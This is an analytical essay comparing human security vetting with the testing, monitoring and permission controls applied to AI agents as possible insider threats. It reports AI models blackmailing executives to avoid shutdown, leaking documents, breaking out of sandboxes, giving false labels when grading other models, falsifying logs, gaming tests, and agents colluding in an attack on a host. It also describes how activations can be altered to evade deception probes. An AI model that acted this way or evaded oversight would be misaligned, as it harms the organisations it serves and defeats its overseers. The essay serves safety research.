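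A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed until the developer changes them. In that respect a model is steadier than a clearance holder, who may start drinking heavily or fall into debt. But small details of a situation can greatly change its behavior. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research in a simulation when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Each version is also used only briefly. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and had replaced it with Mythos 5.2 by 10 November. A good record is therefore some evidence of how the same version will behave in similar situations, but much weaker evidence about its successor.

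Keller answers truthfully partly because a false answer on the clearance questionnaire is a crime. A developer cannot threaten a model with prison, and the nearest equivalent, retraining, changes the model's answers directly. If training rewards a model for denying hidden goals, it will learn to deny them whether or not it has any. Self-reports are more useful when the developer can check them. An agent's computer can log everything the agent does, so a developer can ask the agent what it did and compare the answer with the log, much as investigators check Keller's questionnaire.

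Prosecutors can charge a person who signs a non-disclosure agreement and then breaks it. An AI developer, however, may run thousands of copies of one model at once, most with no memory of what the others have done, so punishing one copy would not deter the rest. The developer can instead withdraw or retrain the model, which affects every copy.

### The blackmail experiments

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested it as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. According to *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025), the model often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic reported that it did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values.

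In June 2025 *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, extended the test to 16 models from several companies and explicitly treated them as possible insider threats. Each model was given a harmless business goal and access to the company's email. It then discovered that the company's plans conflicted with its goal, that an executive meant to shut it down, or both. Nobody asked it to do harm, but the scenarios left it few other ways to protect its goal or avoid being shut down. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. In another scenario, some models leaked confidential documents to a competitor.

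The researchers varied the set-up to find what caused the blackmail. A threat of replacement or a conflict of goals was enough by itself to lead some models to it, but the models almost never blackmailed anyone when both were absent. Instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal information cut one model's rate from 96 per cent to 37 per cent, which would still not reassure an employer if the model were an employee.

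Critics said the scenarios were contrived. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI scheming was repeating the errors of the 1970s ape language studies, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and ran too few controls. A model trained on a lot of fiction may also continue a story as the plot suggests. Kutasov and colleagues partly accept this explanation. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in such stories.

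The Next Web (2026) replied that blackmail does the same harm whether or not the AI was playing a part. That is true, but blackmail committed as role-play would be a weaker predictor of behaviour at work if real offices rarely resembled the test. Unlike an actor, a model has only text from which to judge whether a scene is staged. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55 per cent of runs when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, against 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was in a test, which counts against the view that it was merely performing for its examiners.

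OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude Blackmail Research Shows a Bigger Agentic AI Risk* reports that Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use at the time. In at least one milder case since then, an autonomous agent wrote and published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project, apparently to make him change his mind.

### What later models did

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation, according to The Next Web. How much this proves about the models' motives depends on how Anthropic achieved those scores.

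Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do harm in scenarios much like the test. Misconduct across three tests fell only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, it fell to about 3 per cent. The most efficient training set showed an AI advising people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. Although it did not resemble the test, it did as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times its size. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 per cent.

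Training on near-copies of the blackmail test lowered a model's blackmail rate without reducing misconduct in other simulations. Anthropic had trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, this way. Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Its test result was therefore a poor guide to its character, much as a recruit who has memorised the answers to a security quiz may still be careless with documents. Later models' blackmail rates of zero are better evidence, though those models may have seen published descriptions of the test during training.

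*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests meant to find new failures in AI models. In one simulation, an agent at an AI laboratory had objected to an experiment that its managers then approved. In another, the founder of a failing company asked an agent to help hide a payment to himself. In a third task, the model had to label whether another AI had obeyed its operator. The researchers told the model that a truthful "no" would help train future models to stop refusing requests that many people would think unethical.

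| Model | Changed the experiment without permission (20 runs) | Of these, hid the change | Altered company records (20 runs) | Gave a false label (90 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 11 | 6 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 13 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 1 | 17 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 82% |

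These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers adjusted the scenarios until particular models failed and built the labelling task from cases that Claude models tend to care about. The table is still evidence that trustworthiness isn't a general trait that one test could measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never altered the founder's records but gave false labels four times out of five. GPT-5.5 was inconsistent within a single scenario. It tampered with the records in 13 runs, and in another run it secretly warned the founder's investors. An adjudicator who finds that Keller lied about a debt will doubt her word on other matters, but that inference is much less reliable for a model.

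The false labels also matter because developers use models to grade other models. A laboratory that lets Claude grade Claude is like an agency that lets applicants' relatives adjudicate their cases. The stated consequence was driving the answers: when it was reversed, so that a truthful label would protect the behaviour, Opus 4.8's false labels fell from 74 per cent to 3 per cent. A stricter definition of obedience reduced the Claude models' false labels to between 7 and 23 per cent, and many of them then declined to answer, which Anthropic's rules for Claude permit.

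### When the model recognises the test

Keller may behave better because she knows she is being vetted, but she cannot keep up a pretence with her neighbours for ten years. Tests of AI models are brief, artificial and similar to one another, and newer models are better at recognising them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) described cases in which the model, while searching the web for hard-to-find facts, worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers.

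Early evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues taught OpenAI's o3 to reason about a written rule against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user. Covert actions fell from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent, but the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers altered that reasoning and showed that recognising a test made the model act covertly less often. They could not rule out that this recognition explained part of the improvement.

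The 2026 system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models, suggest that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Anthropic also wrote that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was significant and "not always verbalized", so reading the model's written reasoning will miss some of it.

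Anthropic therefore also looks for awareness of being tested in the model's internal workings. An investigator examines each test transcript with tools for reading the model's internal state, and a judge scores how far that awareness shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness shaped the model's behaviour in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for not saying whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

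Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computer environment meant to contain a model's actions. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. These figures may overstate the improvement in conduct, because Mythos 5.2 also suspected tests more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

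A small outside experiment had a similar result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, on a task that it could pass by cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

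Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of situations when it does not think it is in a test, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. If it fails to recognise a share u of its tests, the chance that it passes n tests without a single failure is

(1 − ur)ⁿ.

A model that never misbehaves always passes. The table shows how often the bad model would also pass 1,000 tests if r were 1 per cent.

| Share of tests the model fails to recognise | Chance of a clean record |
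|---|---|
| All | 1 in 23,000 |
| Half | 1 in 150 |
| One in ten | 37% |
| One in a hundred | 90% |

If a model fails to recognize half of its tests as tests, a clean record is strong evidence that it is good. If it fails to recognize only one in a hundred, someone who initially thought good and bad equally likely should still put the chance that it is bad at about 47 per cent after a clean record. More tests help only if the model mistakes some of them for real use, so one realistic test may provide more evidence than a thousand obvious ones.

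*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) claims that no test before release can detect an "agentic insider threat". This is true only because the survey defines such a threat as a model that behaves correctly under evaluation. Whether real models fit that definition is an open question, and the sandbox results show that tests do catch some misconduct. The survey also describes the worst human insiders as people with a subtly wrong version of their employer's goals. But Aldrich Ames wanted money and Ana Montes served another government, and both understood what their employers wanted.

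A failed test can also mislead. A model that thinks it is in a game may misbehave because nothing seems to be at stake. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its changes to the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it suspected a test and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not.

### How developers reach a verdict

Anthropic gave a typical current verdict in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, when it judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (conduct that departs from what developers and users intend) to be "low". Much of the evidence came from the company's automated behavioural audit. In audits of this kind, one AI system plays the user and the surrounding office while another scores what the tested model does. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best score of any so far across thousands of scenarios. The company had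 added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and said that the testing "still has limits". In separate tests, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

These verdicts build on earlier ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible" and said it did not believe the model had dangerous goals. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already rated very low risk. It said Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties. Agencies also rely on earlier judgments when they accept one another's clearances. The weakness of this approach is that a series of small changes, each acceptable compared with the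 last, can add up to a large change that nobody has assessed as a whole.

Conduct did change the assessment once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during the company's cybersecurity tests. This was more like a reinvestigation after an arrest than a laboratory finding, and it suggests that the earlier tests had made the company too confident.

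Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes", although he tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is low. Clearance adjudicators also weigh facts without assigning them points or numerical weights, so AI companies are not unusual in lacking a formula. The more important difference is that an AI developer is sponsor, investigator and adjudicator at once, and earns money if it approves the system.

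Outside testers only partly make up for this. METR (2026), a non-profit group that measures what AI systems can do, had ten business days with Opus 5.5 and mainly studied whether it would speed up AI research. METR said it had not tried to assess the model's alignment, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic has since warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

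### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

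In clearance terms, these reasons concern candour and obeying rules, which a developer can observe by comparing an agent's account with its logs. None of them concerns loyalty, and OpenAI did not have to decide whether the model meant any harm. The fault may also have come from a change that OpenAI wanted. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company was trying to reduce "model laziness", the tendency to give up on hard tasks, and had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. Press accounts give no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short of the required standard.

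The decision resembles removal from nuclear duty more than a refused clearance, because it allows for a return. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that the company will look for the root cause, reward the right behaviour in further training, and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. The experience of Kutasov and colleagues suggests that rewarding good behaviour in situations like the tests may improve little besides the test results.

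### Deception detectors and the polygraph

Researchers can also try to detect lying from a model's internal computations. As a model produces each word, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. To build a simple detector, or probe, researchers collect activations from answers known to be honest or deceptive and find the weighted sum that best separates the two groups. The probe computes the same sum for a new answer, and a high score suggests deception.

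Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested such probes on an open model from Meta in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). The probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on the National Research Council's accuracy index, compared with a median of 0.86 for the polygraph in laboratory studies. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversation, they caught at least 95 per cent of the deceptive answers. The researchers still thought this too weak for a robust defence. If deceptive answers are rare, most flagged answers would be honest.

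The comparison also overstates how well the probes work, because the deceptive answers mostly came from researchers telling the model to deceive or putting it in a scenario designed to make it do so. Mock crimes weaken the polygraph literature for the same reason. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as a model deceiving for reasons of its own. A wrong answer may be a mistake, a guess or role-play, and researchers cannot get a trustworthy confession by interviewing the model afterwards. In *Liars' Bench* (2025), Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues assembled more than 70,000 lies and honest answers and found that existing detectors systematically failed on some kinds of lie, especially those that could not be identified from the transcript alone, where a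 detector would be most useful.

Results from 2026 are more about what a model recognises than whether it lies. Anthropic's researchers found signs inside Mythos 5 that it represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive while taking them. Such signs would help to separate a mistake from a deliberate breach, which a polygraph examiner can do only by asking. However, evaluation awareness scores depend on how an investigator and a judge interpret the evidence, much as polygraph results depend on how an examiner reads the charts.

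Probes, like polygraphs, are vulnerable to countermeasures. Luke Bailey and colleagues showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that an attacker can change a model's activations to evade a detector while the harmful behaviour continues. Unlike the CIA, a developer can keep the detector out of training, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade it. This takes discipline, because the obvious response to an alarm is to retrain the model until the alarm stops.

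### What a developer can do that an agency cannot

A developer can put a model in the same situation a thousand times, change one sentence, and see what difference it makes. Lynch and colleagues did this when they reversed the consequence of a label. A clearance investigator cannot rerun a person's life, so no adjudicator can learn how Keller would have acted if her debts had been smaller.

Developers can also retest after every change, which would have helped with Ames, whose circumstances changed between polygraphs. They can intervene inside the model too. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising a test, and found that misconduct rose moderately in some tests. Developers could answer most of Cheema's objection by repeating that experiment on each new model and publishing the result.

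The greatest advantage over vetting people is that researchers can deliberately train a disloyal model and test whether examiners detect it. Nobody can test clearance adjudicators this way. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

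Auditors do not always succeed in these trials. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute asked one team to train models that hid their abilities and another to tell them apart from ordinary models. The second team could not do so reliably. Goals planted by researchers also may not resemble ones that arise by accident. But the trials provide a known failure rate on artificial cases, which human vetting does not have.

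### One disposition in every copy

Agencies look for a few spies among millions of people, while a developer assesses one model for disloyalty and the answer applies to every copy. Suppose each person in an office of 1,000 independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being disloyal, and a model used for the same work has the same chance of a disloyal tendency. The office then has about a 10% chance of including at least one disloyal person, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that every copy of the model has the tendency.

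| | Chance that at least one is disloyal | Number disloyal, if any |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | About 1 in 10 | Almost always 1 |
| 1,000 copies of one model | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

The average number is the same in both rows, one tenth of a person or copy. But an organisation can survive one traitor, especially if his colleagues are honest, whereas if a thousand copies share the same bad tendency, there is no honest colleague to notice. Assigning one copy to watch another adds little protection, because nearly all the risk is shared.

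The copies are not quite identical in practice. They receive different instructions and files, and GPT-5.5 acted differently from run to run in the fraud scenario. A bad tendency may therefore appear in only some copies at a time, which makes it harder to find. If it appeared in one task in a million, 10,000 tests would have a 99% chance of missing it, but it would occur about ten times a day in copies that carried out ten million tasks daily.

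Polygraph screening for spies works poorly because spies are rare, but dangerous models may not be. Nobody knows how often training produces a model with a dangerous tendency. If it were one model in ten, a test no better than the polygraph at its sensitive threshold would be right about more than a third of the models it flagged. False alarms would also delay a model by some months instead of harming hundreds of careers, and the developer can spend its whole testing budget on one flagged model.

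The FBI's arrest of Montes gave it evidence about one analyst, but a developer that catches one copy of an AI system has evidence about all the others and can withdraw them the same day. Withdrawing them would remove its whole workforce at once, so the developer has the same reason to overlook a warning as a short-staffed commander in a missile field, on a much larger scale.

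## Limits on AI systems that do not depend on their motives

Agencies sometimes trust the wrong person, so they also limit what each employee can access, require two people for the most dangerous actions, and keep checking the people they have approved. These measures reduce the harm that spies, careless workers, and honest workers who have been tricked can do. Similar measures could reduce the harm from AI agents, whose motives nobody can yet judge reliably.

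### What an agent may open

Organisations usually control an agent through permissions, the settings that determine which files, programs and accounts it can use. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the cyber security agencies of five allied countries advise giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and only the permissions that its approved tasks need. The system should check those permissions every time the agent acts, because an earlier approval may no longer be right. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions, and any authority that one agent passes to another should expire.

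Need-to-know could work better for AI agents than it has for people. A human analyst keeps her access for years and often gains more with each new post. An operator can create an agent for one task, let it open only the twelve files it needs, and delete it an hour later.

Agents also act on behalf of other people, which creates a new problem. Suppose Ruiz, who tracks smugglers' ships, and Webb, who plans naval patrols, share an agent that can open Top Secret intercepts. Webb has only a Secret clearance, but he asks the agent where a ship is. If the system checks only the agent's permissions, the agent can read the radio transcript and give him the answer. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. The remedy is to let the agent open a file only if it belongs to all three of these sets:

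files the agent may open ∩ files the user may open ∩ files the task needs.

Webb's request would fail because the transcript is not in the second set. The third set limits what an outsider can gain by hiding instructions in an email that the agent reads.

Filling in the third set is hard. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its steps. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. Sandhu's rule, which gives a combined document the highest level and all the compartments of its sources, would settle much of the second question, but it does not cover facts that are harmless separately and sensitive together.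 The institute received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

An agent whose permissions are too narrow keeps stopping to ask for more, while one whose permissions are too wide can open almost anything, as Edward Snowden could as a systems administrator. The five countries' agencies therefore advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The National Security Agency, part of the US Defense Department, co-wrote that advice. Yet *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department lets its staff build agents that work with its most sensitive unclassified data. The department has also put AI models on classified networks, though some of those models may only answer questions.

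### Clearances for the people who use powerful models

AI companies also limit what a model will do depending on who is using it. In September 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of "alpha testers" full access to the cyber security features of its GPT-6 Astra model. The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the companies. Everyone else got a version that refuses more requests.

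Refusing cybersecurity requests that could help attackers also hinders defenders, who use many of the same techniques. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had often refused many defenders' requests. These refusals were false positives, because the models could not distinguish defenders from criminals. OpenAI and Anthropic now vet users and unlock features in tiers.

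| Tier | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on several models, but not on Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions | Fewer refusals on Astra too, special cyber models, and authorised attacks to test a system's defences |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, analysis of malicious software |
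| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks to test a system's defences |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

These programmes resemble the clearance system in several ways. Under the rules OpenAI had published by November 2026, approval has no effect until an administrator turns the features on for particular people or projects, much as eligibility alone does not give access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model works like a compartment, because an organisation with Red approval still needs separate permission to use it. Individuals must prove their identity and use a physical security key.

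Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* differs from a security clearance mainly in the evidence it uses. An organisation that applies for Red Team Access must confirm that it runs background checks on its staff, but Anthropic does not describe running those checks itself. It asks for proof of skill, such as professional certificates or published research, and for confirmation that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. A certificate shows that a tester knows how to break into computers, but not that she will attack only the ones she is allowed to, so Anthropic keeps most users' data to look for misuse. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, while agencies recently averaged 148 days for a Top Secret clearance.

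Applicants also have fewer rights. Anthropic may withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days but gets no hearing. These terms are reasonable as long as a refused tester can do her job with other tools. If testers come to depend on two or three companies' models, a refusal could force someone out of her profession, as happened to William Greene. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes a standard framework for this kind of access. A common standard could spare applicants proving the same things to each company, as reciprocity is meant to do for clearances.

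*AI Security Priorities (2026)* proposes a similar system for the staff of AI laboratories, who could steal a model or tamper with it. Employers would look at debts, foreign contacts, criminal records, drug use and social media. Clearance adjudicators use mostly the same signs, which can miss a spy who is healthy and solvent. Many AI researchers have family abroad, so a strict rule on foreign contacts would exclude many loyal people.

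All of these schemes vet people. A cleared tester can still start an agent that attacks systems she never meant it to touch.

### Pairing copies of one model

The five countries' agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and they add a human when the stakes are high. A second agent helps less the more it has in common with the first. In the pairing formula for missile officers, b was the share of the risk that comes from a common cause. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so b is probably close to 1 for them. The table applies that formula to pairs of models, using invented figures that include a 1 in 10,000 chance of each agent doing harm.

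| Who checks the agent | Assumption | Chance that a harmful act gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 1 in 10,000 |
| Another copy of the same model | 90% of the risk is shared | 1 in 11,000 |
| Another developer's model | 10% of the risk is shared | 1 in 100,000 |
| A person | Misses half of harmful acts | 1 in 20,000 |
| A person | Misses one harmful act in 20 | 1 in 200,000 |

The rows for models assume that a well-behaved checker notices every harmful act, which is generous.

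In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking tests, each meant to work in isolation, and had accidentally made some of the tasks impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents began exchanging messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the tests were automatically scored so that they could get credit for tasks they could not complete.

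If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 3.5 per cent of them joined the attack. If each agent had chosen independently, both members of a random pair would have joined about one time in 800. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew joined it, so both members of a random pair from that group would have joined at least four times in five. Someone who studied a random sample of the 20,000 would have concluded that joining was unlikely, although nearly all the agents that met the same situation joined.

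Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. The agents joined anyway, partly because doing so would help the other agents on the board. The missile officers at Malmstrom may have thought in much the same way about sharing test answers.

Shared weights were probably one common cause, since the main participant was a single internal model. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the agents also shared a message board and, often, an impossible task, and some were following the same coordinator. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received assignments traceable to one agent. It is therefore unclear from the incident how much of b came from the weights. GPT-5.6 Sol's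 involvement suggests that a second model from the same developer may not be an independent check.

Officers in a launch crew are different people, so they keep some independence even when they talk to each other all day. Copies of one model have little independence unless they are isolated from each other, so once the agents could communicate, little prevented one agent's failure from spreading to the others.

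*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) suggests using models from different companies to check one another. In the fraud scenario that Lynch and colleagues tested, if runs were independent, two copies of GPT-5.5 would both have altered the company's records 42 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 would both have done so about 3 per cent of the time. But a model that behaves well may still be a poor checker. Opus 4.8 did badly when it had to label another AI's conduct, so a developer should test how well a model checks others before relying on it to do so.

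A human partner shares no weights with the agent but works much more slowly. If an agent asks for approval 400 times a day and each request needs a minute's thought, the approver will spend almost seven hours a day on them. She will soon start approving requests without reading them. The Air Force avoids this by reserving the two-person rule for nuclear weapons and a few other critical things. An operator could require human approval only for acts that are hard to undo, such as deleting records, making payments or contacting outsiders. The approver, like Sam Nolan's partner in the missile field, also has to know the work well enough to recognise a wrong step.

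### Watching agents at work

Continuous vetting checks records of a person's private life, such as arrests and debts. An AI agent has no private life, and nearly everything it does happens on computers whose owners can log it. It has no hands, so it cannot copy secrets onto a notepad as Nathan Laatsch did. Logging an agent also raises fewer privacy concerns than recording an employee's keystrokes, though the logs may contain other people's data.

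The five countries' agencies recommend monitoring an agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, and preventing it from writing to its own logs. They acknowledge that agents may work faster than people can follow and that the logs are long, repetitive and hard to search. The agents on the unauthorised board sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly nine a minute. Only software could have read them all as they came in, and another copy of the same model may share the fault it is supposed to detect.

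The records may also be inaccurate. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators studied, agents had deliberately falsified part of the record. The examples were small tests and easy to notice, but developers who check an agent's account of its work against the log need a log that the agent cannot alter.

According to Greenblatt, OpenAI told a security conference that its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. If an alert about the first board had led to a serious inquiry, staff could have had about two months' warning.

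Outside investigators can check whether a company has understood such a warning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and they took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators said they had marked any cut that was important to their conclusions. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, or whether the planned repairs would be enough.

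Wijk and colleagues could therefore establish what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the cause. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent inquiries into root causes, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. Personnel investigations can also cover both conduct and the failures surrounding it, as the Air Force Inspector General's did in the case of Jack Teixeira. An outside inquiry limited to a company's agents leaves out the people who supervise them.

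### When the model changes

Dana Keller, the radar engineer, is the same person after a promotion, so her record still counts, but a new version of a model may behave differently in ways its developer did not intend, so the old version's record may not apply to it. Martin and Mercer warn that new risks can develop if an upgraded system does not get the same scrutiny as the original.

Companies differ on whether a user's approval carries over to new models. OpenAI's Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on its successors, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic's tiers cover its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models from certain versions onward, so an approved user normally gets the next version too. These rules govern users' access, but they also determine how soon people can use a new model with fewer safeguards.

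A good record can put an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves in ordinary work. If a version completes n tasks without a failure, its failure rate is probably below about 3/n, because a model that failed more often would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of that record. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tasks. If the developer replaces the model after 70 days, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, and the count starts again, the new version needs about 430 clean tasks a day to reach 30,000 in another 70 days.

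A busy agent can do that easily, but no human employee could. So the record should start again with each version, at least for work that is common and easy to check. The calculation assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, so it is a poor guide to rare situations. The Hugging Face agents, for example, had done nothing remarkable until they found the board.

The nuclear Personnel Reliability Program re-screens people who return from a long absence during which they were not observed, but does not make them start over. A developer could likewise repeat the tests most relevant to a new version's job and give it narrow permissions at first. The five countries' agencies recommend giving an agent more independence in stages and reducing it after failures. They also advise testing agents with different tools and levels of access, so a model that gains access to a company's payments may need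 new checks even if its weights have not changed.

A rule similar to the ban on pairing two people with interim certification should also apply to AI systems. An operator should not use one copy of a newly released model to check another. The operator can keep the previous version as a checker for some months, an option no employer has with a person, though the two versions probably still share much of their risk.

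### Should an AI system hold a clearance?

In early 2025, Martin and Mercer proposed treating AI systems as possible insiders. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They compare a model's published documentation to a CV and suggest that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep something like a criminal record for models. They acknowledge that no part of pre-employment screening maps directly onto an AI system, and they think "benign intentions" is a less clear idea for software than integrity, competence or consistency.

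Pistillo and colleagues propose that the US government adapt its adjudicative guidelines and Trusted Workforce 2.0 to AI. Most federal rules on insider threats refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes that look for human insiders may not cover an AI model with the same access. Under their proposal, agencies would test each model in the setting where they planned to use it, monitor it continuously, list the behaviours that would disqualify it, and have procedures for withdrawing its access and reviewing the case.

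The gap is real, but the claim that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from that of people goes too far. Prosecution deters many people but not models, and all copies of a disloyal model could be disloyal, whereas one spy's disloyalty does not quickly spread to colleagues. Simply assessing a model under the thirteen guidelines used for security clearances would cover foreign relatives and drinking but not what all its copies would do at once.

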